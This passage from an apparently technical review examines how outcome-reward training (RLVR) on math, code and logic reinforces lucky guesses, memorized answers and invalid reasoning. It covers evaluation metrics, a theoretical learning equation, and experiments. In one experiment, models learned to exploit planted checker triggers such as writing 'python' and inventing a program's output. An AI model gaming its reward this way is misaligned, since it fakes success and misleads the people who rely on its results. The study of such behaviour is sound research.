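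DAPO's rule of discarding groups with uniform rewards makes this problem worse on the hardest problems. If a model cannot solve a problem validly but reaches the correct answer 2 percent of the time, 72 percent of its groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer and are discarded. The remaining 28 percent stay in training only because they contain false positives. Builders can reduce this effect by filtering out problems with guessable answers.

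Training only on integer answers may have another drawback. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, found that DAPO training did not improve results on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems and free-form answers. They suggest this is because Minerva doesn't match the training data. They also point out that programming tasks are much harder to solve by guessing, because the checker runs the submitted program instead of comparing one short answer.

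### Measures that discount lucky guesses

Pass@k is especially vulnerable to guessing because it counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If a model has any chance of producing the correct answer, Pass@k approaches 1 as k grows. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows this with probability problems whose test answers take only 30 different values. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without further training, reached a Pass@k of 1 within 8,192 attempts. Guessing at random among the 30 values would reach about 0.97 in 100 attempts.

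One proposed measure, Cover@τ, is the fraction of problems on which at least a proportion τ of the model's responses are correct. Suppose model A answers every problem correctly half the time, while model B always answers half the problems correctly and never the others. Both average 50 percent on a single attempt. With ten attempts per problem, A gets at least one correct answer on 99.9 percent of problems, and B on 50 percent. On Cover@0.8, B still scores 50 percent, but A scores 0 because it answers each problem correctly only half the time.

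Pass@k turns out to be a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ:

$$\text{Pass@}k = \int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau \; d\tau$$

When k = 1, every τ has equal weight. When k = 1,024, 64 percent of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.001, which are success rates that blind guessing on the AIME would achieve. The chance of guessing correctly at least once in 1,024 attempts is also 64 percent, because both figures come from the same formula.

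Dragoi and colleagues also trained models on five kinds of problems and tested them on variants of those problems. The untrained model had a success rate of at least 20 percent on 14.9 percent of the test problems, and a model trained with GRPO did so on 22.7 percent. When the required success rate was 80 percent, the figures were 1.1 and 12.0 percent. The trained model therefore met the lower threshold on about 1.5 times as many problems as the untrained model, and the higher threshold, which required more consistency, on about 11 times as many.

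The problem is more extreme when a task has only a few possible answers. In *Training LLMs for EHR-Based Reasoning Tasks via Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Wu and Sun (2025) trained models on health-record tasks, some with only three possible labels, such as whether a patient is eligible for a clinical trial, excluded from it or irrelevant to it. They used Pass@k to judge whether a model knew enough to benefit from RLVR, but lucky guesses made the model look more competent than it was. Their stricter version, Reliable Pass@k, requires at least ⌈k/C⌉ + 2 of the k responses to be correct, where C is the number of possible labels and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. It also requires the responses to largely agree, which they define as an entropy below 0.8 log C.

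With 12 responses and three labels, six must be correct. Random guessing would pass the ordinary test 99 percent of the time but meet both new conditions only 2.5 percent of the time.

Lin and colleagues did not design the measure for mathematics, but one can work out how it would apply to the AIME. The entropy condition would have no effect, because 12 responses cannot be varied enough to violate it. The other condition would require three correct answers out of 12. A model guessing among 50 candidates would meet it 0.15 percent of the time, while its ordinary Pass@12 would be 22 percent. A model that validly solved a problem once in a hundred attempts would almost never meet it either, so the measure would exclude rare valid solutions as well as lucky guesses. Cover@τ has the same drawback.

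Neither measure takes the reasoning into account, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge for theirs. A model that always applies the false rule about powers of 7, or that has memorized the answer, gets $7^{100}$ right every time and would get a perfect score on both. To exclude these cases, Wen and colleagues use verified Pass@k, which counts a success only if the answer is correct and a second model accepts the reasoning.

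### Guessing or memorization

Yuan and colleagues doubt that guessing explains most miracle steps. They had their outcome-trained model give final answers without written reasoning, and used beam search, which keeps the most probable partial outputs at each stage, to find its 64 most likely answers to each problem. The correct answer was among them for between 33 and 73 percent of problems, depending on the benchmark. By comparison, 64 different integers picked at random from 0 to 999 would include the correct one 6.4 percent of the time.

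The list included the correct answer most often for problems on which the model had produced miracle steps (83 percent, compared with 63 percent for problems with other kinds of false positives).

Yuan and colleagues consider four explanations. They think few of the problems were easy, since the model solved fewer than 20 percent of the competition-level ones on a single attempt even with written reasoning. They argue that if a small answer set or rough estimation were the main cause, the model should have done much worse on OlympiadBench, where answers include expressions, intervals and functions, than on the AIME, but they describe the rates as comparable. That leaves memorization from the model's original training as a likely contributor.

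This argument rules out blind guessing, but it is weaker against informed guessing, because an open-ended problem may have few plausible answers even though the format allows infinitely many. The OlympiadBench answers that Yuan and colleagues print include 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x, which are among the first things anyone would try. A model might find 1/x more easily than 809. The rates are also only loosely "comparable", since the highest among the four benchmarks is more than twice the lowest.

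The paper's examples look a lot like informed guessing. It prints 13 of the model's candidates for each of three AIME problems. One problem asks for the product of two sides of a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13. This product equals the circle's diameter times one of the triangle's heights, so a multiple of 13 is a sensible guess. Twelve of the 13 candidates are multiples of 13, including the correct answer, 468. Only 77 integers from 0 to 999 are multiples of 13, and 64 different random guesses among them would include the correct one 83 percent of the time. Another problem asks how many integers up to 2,024 have a certain property, and its candidates include exactly a half, a quarter and three quarters of 2,024.

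The model could therefore do well on this test without remembering anything, by picking out the numbers the answer is likely to depend on. It didn't need the AIME's limit of 999 either, since nine of the 39 printed candidates are larger than that. Yuan and colleagues read the lists as a sign that the model draws on relevant knowledge instead of guessing naively. That is fair, but this could be knowledge of how such problems usually work out rather than of the answer itself.

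The higher rate for miracle steps doesn't settle the matter either, because a model could jump to the correct result after a failed derivation if it had memorized the answer or if the answer was easy to guess. Yuan and colleagues list guessability and estimation among the factors that may contribute.

Wen and colleagues had a similar difficulty with two older benchmarks, MATH-500 and AMC23. A base model could solve the problems after enough attempts, but they could not tell whether the problems were easy for it or it had seen them before, because they did not know exactly what was in its training data.

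### Separating the answer format from the problem

Ren and colleagues offer some evidence that answer format matters. The share of solutions that used shortcuts ranged from 16 percent on PHYBench, a physics benchmark, to 42 percent on the mathematics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Difficulty alone does not explain the difference, since PHYBench is among the hardest benchmarks they used. They suggest that integers, and answers that identify something such as a compound, are easier to search for than symbolic formulas.

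They rightly call the pattern suggestive and make no causal claim. The two benchmarks differ in both subject and answer format, and even within Humanity's Last Exam, the shortcut rate was lower in physics (27 percent) than in mathematics (41 percent). Their analysis of answer formats also relied on an early version of the automatic judge, which agreed with human experts on about 73 percent of solutions. The hack rate also includes shortcuts that led to wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often shortcuts produced correct ones.

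Another result fits their suggestion. Numerical search, enumeration and pattern guessing made up about 25 percent of the shortcuts in mathematics, but no more than 7 percent in physics or chemistry. Ren and colleagues explain that these strategies need a target that is easy to check. But features other than the answer format can also make a mathematics problem easy to search, such as small cases that a model can calculate.

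Both studies compare different problems, so neither can isolate the effect of the answer set's size. A better experiment would pose the same problems in several formats. One version of the circle problem could ask for the smallest x itself, another for k + m + n, a third for the last digit of that sum, and a fourth for whether x is less than 3. Every version should mention the form $k - m\sqrt{n}$, because otherwise some versions would give a hint that the others lacked. Graders would then check the reasoning behind each correct answer. If the size of the answer set matters, correct answers should become more common as the set shrinks, while valid derivations stay about as common as before.

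Including both published problems and new ones written after the model's training data ended would help separate guessing from memorization. A model that remembers $11 - 6\sqrt{2}$ can add up the three numbers or compare the value with 3, so memorization should help with published problems in every format. Guessing should also work on new problems, and should work best where the format leaves the fewest plausible answers. To measure the effect on training, researchers could train copies of the same model on the different versions and test them all on the same new problems.

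## When training should reinforce invalid solutions, in theory

On a hard problem, false positives can outnumber valid solutions among the rewarded responses. Even then, in the simplest mathematical model, training makes invalid reasoning less common. Every false positive gets a positive score, but the many invalid attempts that miss the answer count against invalid reasoning and outweigh those scores.

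### Why valid reasoning usually gains

Rad and colleagues divide the responses to a problem into good and bad, and calculate how the share of bad responses changes during training. They designed the model for checkers that make mistakes, so "good" meant a correct response. But the mathematics also works if "good" means a response with valid reasoning.

Under this reading, a valid response earns the reward with probability h and an invalid one with probability g, the hit rate. The difference between them is

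$$J = h - g$$

Let p be the share of all responses that contain invalid reasoning. The average reward is then $(1-p)h + pg$, or $h - Jp$. In a large group, GRPO's normalization then gives valid responses an average score of $Jp/\sigma$ and invalid ones $-J(1-p)/\sigma$, where σ is again the standard deviation of the rewards. The gap between the two averages is $J/\sigma$, and from it Rad and colleagues derive the rate at which p changes:

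$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Here t is training time and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The factor $p(1-p)$ appears twice. It enters once because an update compares the two kinds of response, and there is little to compare when almost all are of one kind. It enters again because a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the model's parameters change. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction:

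- If J is above zero, valid responses earn more on average, and the invalid share falls toward 0.
- If J is zero, both kinds earn the same, and the invalid share changes only by chance.
- If J is below zero, invalid responses earn more, and their share rises toward 1.

The condition for learning, h > g, does not depend on how common valid solutions are. Suppose 1 percent of responses are valid and always earn the reward, and invalid ones have a hit rate of 0.02. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are valid and 198 are false positives. All 298 get a score of about +5.7. The other 9,702, also invalid, each get about −0.18, which brings the average score for invalid responses down to −0.06. Training should therefore make valid reasoning more common, even though about two thirds of the solutions it rewards are invalid.

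At this starting point, however, the invalid share falls about 200 times more slowly than it would if half the responses were valid.

By this standard, most mathematics problems are safe. If the program accepts every valid solution, J is close to 1 for blind guessing on the AIME and 0.5 for blind guessing on a yes-or-no question. According to Rad and colleagues, a lower J changes the speed of learning but not its final outcome, as long as J stays positive.

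They tested the theoretical model by training Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with three billion parameters, on Python programming. They ran each program on a set of tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random before using them as rewards. Before this training, Qwen2.5-3B solved about 12.8 percent of the validation problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Solved after training |
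|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |

The two runs with J = 0.3 differ because σ differs. With 87 percent of programs wrong at the start, the equation gives a σ of about 0.44 for the checker that accepts wrong programs and 0.19 for the checker that rejects correct programs, so learning should begin about 2.3 times faster with the second. Rad and colleagues connect the difference to speeds late in training, but by their own formulas, learning at that stage should be faster with the first. In mathematics, a high hit rate should therefore do more damage than an equally high rate of rejected valid solutions, at least while most responses are invalid.

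These results support the equation for wrong programs and random errors, but they do not test whether it holds when "good" means "valid". Rad and colleagues left mathematics to future work.

### The same inequality in a theorem about reasoning

Wen and colleagues' theorem assumes that correct reasoning is more likely than incorrect reasoning to produce the correct answer. They call this assumption the Logic Prior, because they expect a model to have acquired enough knowledge and logic in its original training to satisfy it. They conclude that, on average, GRPO gives valid reasoning a positive score and invalid reasoning a negative one, so the probability of valid reasoning rises with every update.

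The proof compares each kind of response with the group average, which lies between h and g whenever the model produces both kinds. If h is larger, valid responses are above the average and invalid ones below it. Their scores are again $Jp/\sigma$ and $-J(1-p)/\sigma$. The Logic Prior is therefore the same condition as J > 0, except that Wen and colleagues assume a perfect answer checker. They also assume a large group whose rewards are not all equal.

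They expect the gap between h and g to widen during training, as reasoning becomes sounder and accidental successes rarer, but they do not prove this. They also note that the theorem's guarantee covers only the problems used in training.

The Logic Prior is plausible as a claim about averages, because a valid derivation leads to the correct answer and most invalid ones don't. Wen and colleagues concede that it may fail when a model's biases or false beliefs happen to produce correct answers. They suspect that this explains why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions are hard to read and mix languages. That is a stretch, since a proof can switch from English to Chinese and still be valid.

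### When no valid solution turns up

If every response is invalid, p equals 1 and the right side of the equation is zero, whatever the value of J. Rad and colleagues conclude that RLVR cannot create a kind of solution that the model never samples. They model each problem separately, but in practice a language model may learn a method on easier problems and then use it on one where all its responses had been invalid.

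Invalid solutions that reach the correct answer by luck still earn rewards, so training raises their probability relative to the other invalid solutions. The group contains no valid solutions for training to reinforce as well.

Much the same happens when valid solutions are possible but very rare. Suppose the model solves a problem validly once in 1,000 attempts, with a hit rate of 0.02 and groups of 16. Only 1.6 percent of groups contain a valid solution, while about 27 percent contain a lucky one and no valid one. On average the updates still favor valid reasoning, because the few groups with a valid solution raise its probability so much. But a training run that visits the problem 20 times has a 73 percent chance of producing no valid solution to it.

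In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that reinforcing invalid solutions can be useful at this stage. They describe such solutions as stepping stones that let a model reach correct answers before it can derive them properly. As evidence, they sorted problems by how often a model answered them correctly, as a proxy for the stage of learning. Invalid reasoning produced a large share of the correct answers on problems the model rarely got right and a much smaller share on problems it usually got right.

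That pattern would appear even if the model learned nothing from lucky solutions, because at a constant hit rate the false-positive share falls as valid solutions become more common. Whether a lucky solution helps probably depends on what it contains. One that correctly narrows the last three digits of $3^{2026}$ to 50 candidates and then guesses includes part of a real solution, unlike one that states a remembered answer after an irrelevant calculation.

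### Recalled answers

A model that has memorized the answer to a published problem can give it after almost any argument. The hit rate for invalid responses is then close to 1, so J is close to zero and these responses earn nearly the same average outcome reward as valid derivations.

J can even be negative. Suppose valid derivations earn the reward 95 percent of the time, because the program sometimes rejects their notation, while recalled answers with invalid derivations earn it 99 percent of the time. J is then −0.04, and training slowly favors recall.

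Models could realistically be recalling answers on older benchmarks. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from the first 60 percent of each problem, while Llama3.1-8B reconstructed 3.8 percent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that RLVR can switch a model from reasoning to memorized answers, and traces the switch to particular layers of the network.

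Some results on these benchmarks do not fit the J equation. Random rewards give J = 0, so they should produce no systematic improvement, yet Gupta and Joshi report that they raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about the reason. One group attributes the gain to GRPO's clip, which can amplify the model's existing tendency to reason in code, another to memorized problems, and a third to the strength of the original model. Most of the gain disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The equation leaves out such effects. Rad and colleagues show that the clip does not influence the main trend when updates are small, but real updates may not be small enough.

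### Competition between methods

J depends on the average hit rate of all invalid reasoning, but a particular invalid method can do much better than that average. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) represents the chance of picking the right option after invalid reasoning as a mixture of random guessing and systematic preference. Training cannot make a model better at blind guessing, but it can lead the model to use a systematic preference more often if that preference earns rewards.

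Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, follow several methods at once. In their model, a language model first selects a reasoning pattern r and then produces an answer, which is correct with a fixed probability s(r). Training rewards correct answers and penalizes drift from the original model with strength β. They prove that the best possible policy uses each pattern with probability

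$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(r) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)\,e^{s(r)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(r)$ is the pattern's original probability and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Validity does not appear in the formula. With β = 0.001, which they give as a typical value, a pattern that succeeds one percentage point more often than another has its odds against that pattern multiplied by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. As β approaches zero, the most successful pattern takes over completely, whether or not it is valid.

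The success rate here is for a method as the model carries it out, mistakes included, which makes the condition stricter than h > g. Even if every completed valid derivation earns the reward, the model may make a mistake before completing one. If the derivation has ten steps and the model gets each right 90 percent of the time, independently, the method succeeds on 35 percent of attempts, while guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question succeeds on 50 percent. J is positive because completed valid responses earn the reward more often than invalid ones, but guessing earns more reward until the model makes fewer mistakes.

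Even when the valid method is the most successful, a shortcut that often succeeds can hold it back. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the best pattern starts with 5 percent of responses, the second-best with 70 percent, and the others together with 25 percent. Suppose the best is a valid method that always succeeds, the second-best is an invalid shortcut that succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the others never succeed.

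| Method | Initial share | Success rate | Difference from the average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid method | 5% | 100% | +0.53 |
| Shortcut | 70% | 60% | +0.13 |
| Other invalid reasoning | 25% | 0% | −0.47 |

The average reward is 0.47. Invalid reasoning as a whole has a hit rate of 0.44, so J is 0.56, well above zero. But the shortcut also earns more than the average reward, and the model samples it 14 times as often as the valid method. In the equations of Chen and colleagues, each pattern has its own parameter, which changes in proportion to how often the model uses that pattern. In a numerical solution from this starting point, the valid method falls from 5 to about 4.5 percent of responses while the shortcut grows from 70 to 88 percent. The valid method begins to gain only after that.

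This contradicts the last step of the theorem by Wen and colleagues, in which the probability of valid reasoning rises with every update. They prove that valid reasoning has the higher average score throughout, but this does not guarantee that the probability rises when invalid methods differ in how often they succeed and how often the model uses them. Rad and colleagues avoid the problem in their version with many methods by giving all bad methods the same chance of a reward.

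A different update rule, under which each method's share grew in direct proportion to its score, would also let the valid method gain from the beginning. The shortcut would still grow for a while, since its score is also above the average.

Chen and colleagues prove that training finds the best pattern quickly if the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every other pattern. Here the overall accuracy is 0.47, which is below another pattern's success rate of 0.6. For such cases they derive an upper limit on the delay, which can grow faster than exponentially as the best pattern becomes rarer. The real delay may be much shorter, but the limit can be too large to guarantee that training finds the best pattern within a fixed budget.

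Their assumption of fixed success rates is also a simplification. In their experiments, the success rates of individual patterns sometimes stayed nearly constant during training, most clearly in a number puzzle. But if a model becomes more accurate at each step of a valid derivation, the derivation's success rate could overtake that of a shortcut that cannot improve.

### Training that ends too soon

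These results all describe the outcome that training moves toward, but it may stop before reaching that outcome, because groups with only correct answers give no signal to learn from.

Wen and colleagues observed this when they repeated the DAPO training recipe. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the fully optimized training problems correctly almost every time. But for the median problem, another language model judged the reasoning valid in only about 70 percent of the solutions that reached the correct answer.

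The numbers imply that the remaining invalid reasoning had a very high hit rate. Suppose the model answers a problem correctly 99 percent of the time and 30 percent of those correct solutions are invalid. Even if every wrong answer also came from invalid reasoning, invalid reasoning would reach the correct answer 97 percent of the time. J would be at most about 0.03, and 85 percent of groups of 16 would contain no wrong answer and therefore provide no training signal.

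Competition between methods would produce this pattern. Training eliminates invalid methods that usually fail and leaves those that usually succeed, so g can rise during training, although Wen and colleagues hope it will fall. But an error in a side remark that never affects the answer would also survive, so a high hit rate at this stage does not necessarily mean the model has learned a dangerous shortcut.

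### Random and exploitable errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested what happens when a model can learn to earn undeserved rewards. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which a program can always determine the right answer, and deliberately introduced errors into the checker. These errors are different from false positives, but in both cases the question is whether training amplifies responses that should not have earned a reward.

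Egashira and colleagues call an error random if it is equally likely for every right answer, or for every wrong one. A systematic error depends on something in the problem or the response, such as a particular word. They trained two open models with DAPO for 500 steps, using four responses to each of 64 problems at a time, then tested them on 500 new sums.

| Change to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
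|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of the correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of the wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts wrong answers that are off by less than 10 percent | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models solved 20.6 and 16.2 percent of the sums with the sampling settings used in training. Random errors lowered Qwen's score by at most a few points, as the J equation suggests, but lowered OLMo's by more. The word triggers lowered scores far more than random errors did.

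The two words had different effects because the model learned a different way of responding with each. With "Certainly", it added the word at the beginning and mostly continued to calculate correctly. Once nearly every response earned the reward, the reward provided little further training signal, and accuracy leveled off. With "python", the model wrote a short program, made up its output and gave an arbitrary number as the answer.

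In the "python" run, the checker still accepted every correct answer, so h was 1, g could not exceed it, and J was never negative. The model with two kinds of response therefore predicts that accuracy should not fall, but it fell almost to zero because the methods competed. At the start, honest calculation earned a reward about one time in five, while writing "python" earned one every time.

An error rate measured before training would not have revealed the danger, because a model that rarely writes the trigger word rarely benefits from it. The initial rate is therefore low, and J is close to 1. Egashira and colleagues show the same problem with approximate answers. Accepting errors on only one side of the correct value means accepting fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but it led to worse results. Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training, but their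 equation gives only the direction of learning at each moment and does not forecast how the rates will change.

To predict the outcome, Egashira and colleagues calculated a trigger's conditional advantage, the average GRPO score that responses containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker. They then trained OLMo with about 60 three-token triggers, one per run. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. When the trigger was "reason step by", which appeared in 12.8 percent of the original responses, the model ended up repeating its instructions and got a true reward of 0.02. "To the result" was about as common but tended to accompany correct work, and the reward leveled off at 0.68. "Let me verify" was rarer and had a negative conditional advantage. The model stopped using it and reached 0.89.

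Making the trigger less reliable also helped. When "python" triggered an undeserved reward only 80 percent of the time, Qwen's accuracy began to collapse but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models did not exploit the word. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that quantity comes from the perfect checker and does not depend on how often the trigger works. A simpler explanation is that calculating accurately eventually brings more reward than a trigger that works half the time. The temporary collapse at 80 percent looks like the delay that Chen and colleagues describe, in which a shortcut spreads until the average reward exceeds the shortcut's reward.

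Training can reinforce a method, good or bad, only if the method appears in the samples. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and the trigger did not affect it.

The experiments involve planted triggers and one simple task, so they provide little evidence about how often real shortcuts take over. They do suggest that the most concerning false positives come from false rules that work on a whole family of training problems. Such a rule is more like a trigger word, since the model can use it again and get more correct answers. A blind guess among 1,000 integers resembles a random error, because the model has nothing to repeat that would make its next guess better.

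Egashira and colleagues could see the collapse because the accepted answers were wrong. If an invalid method instead earned its reward through correct answers, accuracy on the training problems would rise, and the damage would appear only when someone read the solutions or tried the model on problems where the method fails.

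## What training experiments show about the reasoning

Accuracy can rise substantially in RLVR even when rewards are random and so carry no information about correctness. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps and changing only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark.

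| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards give a model no information about which solutions work, so a similar gain from correct rewards and random rewards is not, by itself, evidence that correct rewards improved the model's reasoning.

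### Where the unearned gains came from

Shao and colleagues point to the model's habit of writing Python code that it cannot run. Before training, 65 percent of its MATH-500 responses contained code, and 60.9 percent of those were correct, compared with 28.0 percent of the rest. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to about 90 percent or more. But if both success rates stayed the same, using code on every problem would raise accuracy by only 11.5 points, to 60.9 percent, which leaves almost half of the gain from coin-flip rewards unexplained.

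Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, attribute the effect mainly to contamination, the presence of the benchmark's problems in the model's original training data. One sign is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete truncated MATH-500 problems. Given only the first 60 percent of each problem, it also answered 53.6 percent of them correctly. A related model, Qwen2.5-7B, was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is" and reproduced the rest of the question word for word, asking when $2^{24}$ is a perfect nth power, then correctly answered 7. On LiveMathBench problems from May 2025, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the truncated problems and answered 2 percent correctly.

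Wu and colleagues then trained the same model on randomly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have seen before. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved its accuracy. Random rewards made training unstable and did not reliably improve accuracy, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

This is good evidence that the model remembered benchmark problems, but the arithmetic test doesn't isolate memory, because long sums differ from competition problems in many other ways. Wu and colleagues also found that the official chat format lowered the original model's score, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the score it had without that format, which requires no memorization. A comparison in Shao and colleagues' results is more informative because it uses two years of the same contest. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and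 correct rewards by 15.3. On AIME 2025, which postdates the model's training data, rewards other than correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards did clearly better. Each contest has only 30 problems, so these figures are rough.

Even a real gain in accuracy on new problems may have little to do with better arguments. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the models they started from, all of which already wrote long solutions. It split each change in accuracy into three parts: finishing before the limit on response length, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the original model had finished and got wrong eight times out of eight, minus the problems that only the original model solved. With limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82 percent of the change. In the 16 cases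 where the original model already had enough room during training, accuracy on physics problems rose mainly because finished answers were right more often, by 3.2 points on average. Newly solved problems added about 0.3 points across all 20 models. A model can finish sooner or be right more often whether or not its reasoning is valid.

### Reading the solutions to AIME problems

Wen and colleagues examined the reasoning. They drew up to 1,024 solutions per AIME problem from Qwen2.5-32B and from DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after DAPO training. On ordinary Pass@k, the untrained model caught up with the trained one as k grew and then overtook it. On verified Pass@k, the trained model stayed ahead at every k on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, with a wider gap on AIME 2025.

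One of the untrained model's lucky solutions shows why the two measures disagree. The corners of a rhombus ABCD lie on the hyperbola

$$\frac{x^2}{20} - \frac{y^2}{24} = 1$$

and its diagonals cross at the origin. The task is to find the greatest number that is less than $BD^2$ for every such rhombus. The model assumed that the rhombus had to be a square, for which $BD^2$ is actually 960. It then placed a corner at (a/2, a/2), where a is the length of the diagonal. That point is too far from the origin by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, which halved the result to 480. This is the correct answer.

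The judge in this comparison was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that read each solution three times. Repeated readings matter at large k. If the judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of invalid solutions and the untrained model has 20 lucky answers to a problem, the judge would accept at least one of them on a single reading 88 percent of the time. Requiring three acceptances would cut this to 2 percent if the readings were independent, but three readings by one model probably share some errors.

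Wrongly accepting the untrained model's lucky answers would raise its score, so such errors cannot explain why it fell behind the trained model. The gap could come from the judge wrongly rejecting the untrained model's valid solutions, since the judge's instructions count missing steps as a fault and might penalize terse solutions. Wen and colleagues manually inspected problems where the untrained model had a few correct answers but no accepted solution, and they agreed with the judge that the errors were critical. This makes the gap fairly convincing, though the trained model may also have become better at writing errors that the judge misses.

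The researchers used the same judge to follow their repeat of the DAPO training, which took 32 graphics processors more than two weeks and reached about 44 percent on AIME 2024. Verified accuracy on that contest improved noticeably within the first 20 steps. On the training problems, the average share of correct answers with valid reasoning rose throughout the run, as their theorem predicts, but much more slowly than accuracy. After 180 steps, the success rate was close to 100 percent on most of the problems that the untrained model had solved at least once in 64 attempts, but the share of correct answers with valid reasoning was lower.

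Another of their experiments suggests that many of the flawed solutions were still useful. They trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate solutions from several stages of the run. Solutions from later stages produced better models, even when the copies learned only from solutions the judge had rejected. Copies trained on the final model's solutions roughly matched its accuracy on AIME. A late solution with an error therefore probably contains more sound mathematics than an early one, but the comparison relies mostly on final answers, so it is weak evidence of whether the errors themselves became less serious.

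The gap also depends on the starting model. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had already learned to reason by imitating a stronger model's solutions. Wen and colleagues compared it with Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, which had received further RLVR training. They found no clear difference on AIME at large k, even on verified Pass@k. RLVR mainly made this model succeed more often on a single attempt. Yang's results for models that already wrote long solutions fit this pattern.

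### Checking every step of a logic proof

A program can replace the judge if the problems are simple enough to formalize. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated logic problems that list facts and rules about people with made-up properties, followed by four candidate statements. Exactly one follows from the facts and rules. Each of the others would also follow if the generator had not removed or reversed one premise, so the model has to search for the step where the proof fails.

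Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, was trained with DAPO, and its reward depended only on which statement it chose. The audit used problems with proofs eight levels deep and rules that can apply to anyone. Accuracy on such problems had risen from 34 to 90 percent in 98 training steps.

The trained model answered 500 new problems four times each and got 1,768 of the 2,000 answers right. A program extracted every plain assertion from these correct responses, such as a statement that a person has a certain property. A theorem prover then checked whether each assertion followed from the problem's facts. The last column gives the results for a second copy of the model, which Wang and colleagues had trained to imitate correct proofs.

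| Correct responses | Rewarded for answers | Trained on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Assertions per response | 50.5 | 6.6 |
| Assertions that follow from the facts | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Final answer supported by earlier assertions | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The 10.6 percent of answers without support is an upper limit on unsupported guesses, because the program also rejects valid arguments that skip a step or eliminate the other options. By a rough calculation, if every wrong answer came from a blind guess among four options, about 4 percent of the correct answers would be lucky guesses.

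A response that supports its answer can still contain mistakes. The average response made 50.5 assertions, and 5.4 percent of them, or nearly three, did not follow from the facts. The prover also passed any true assertion, whatever reason the model gave for it. Wang and colleagues report no audit of the original model, so the results show that a model can learn to write mostly sound proofs from answer rewards alone, but not how much training improved the proofs.

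Random rewards did not help, leaving accuracy on the logic problems at 32 percent, and rewards for format alone left it at 37 percent. Both also made responses shorter, while correct rewards lengthened them from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens. The copy that imitated proofs wrote cleaner proofs than the RLVR-trained model and did better on logic (97 percent), but its average on eight mathematics and science benchmarks fell from 49 to 24 percent, while the RLVR-trained model's average rose to 56 percent.

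### Whether the answer depends on the reasoning

A valid proof may have played no part in producing the answer that follows it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested for this by cutting the reasoning short. They let the model read the question and the first k tokens of its own reasoning, made it answer immediately, and recorded the probability $p_k$ of the answer it had originally given. Their measure, causal importance of reasoning (CIR), compares this with the probability $p_T$ after all T tokens:

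$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model would give the same answer with or without its reasoning, CIR is close to zero. If the probability jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, CIR is half its maximum. A model that works out the answer in the first tenth of its response and spends the rest checking it would score only a tenth of the maximum, even though it needed that early reasoning to reach the answer.

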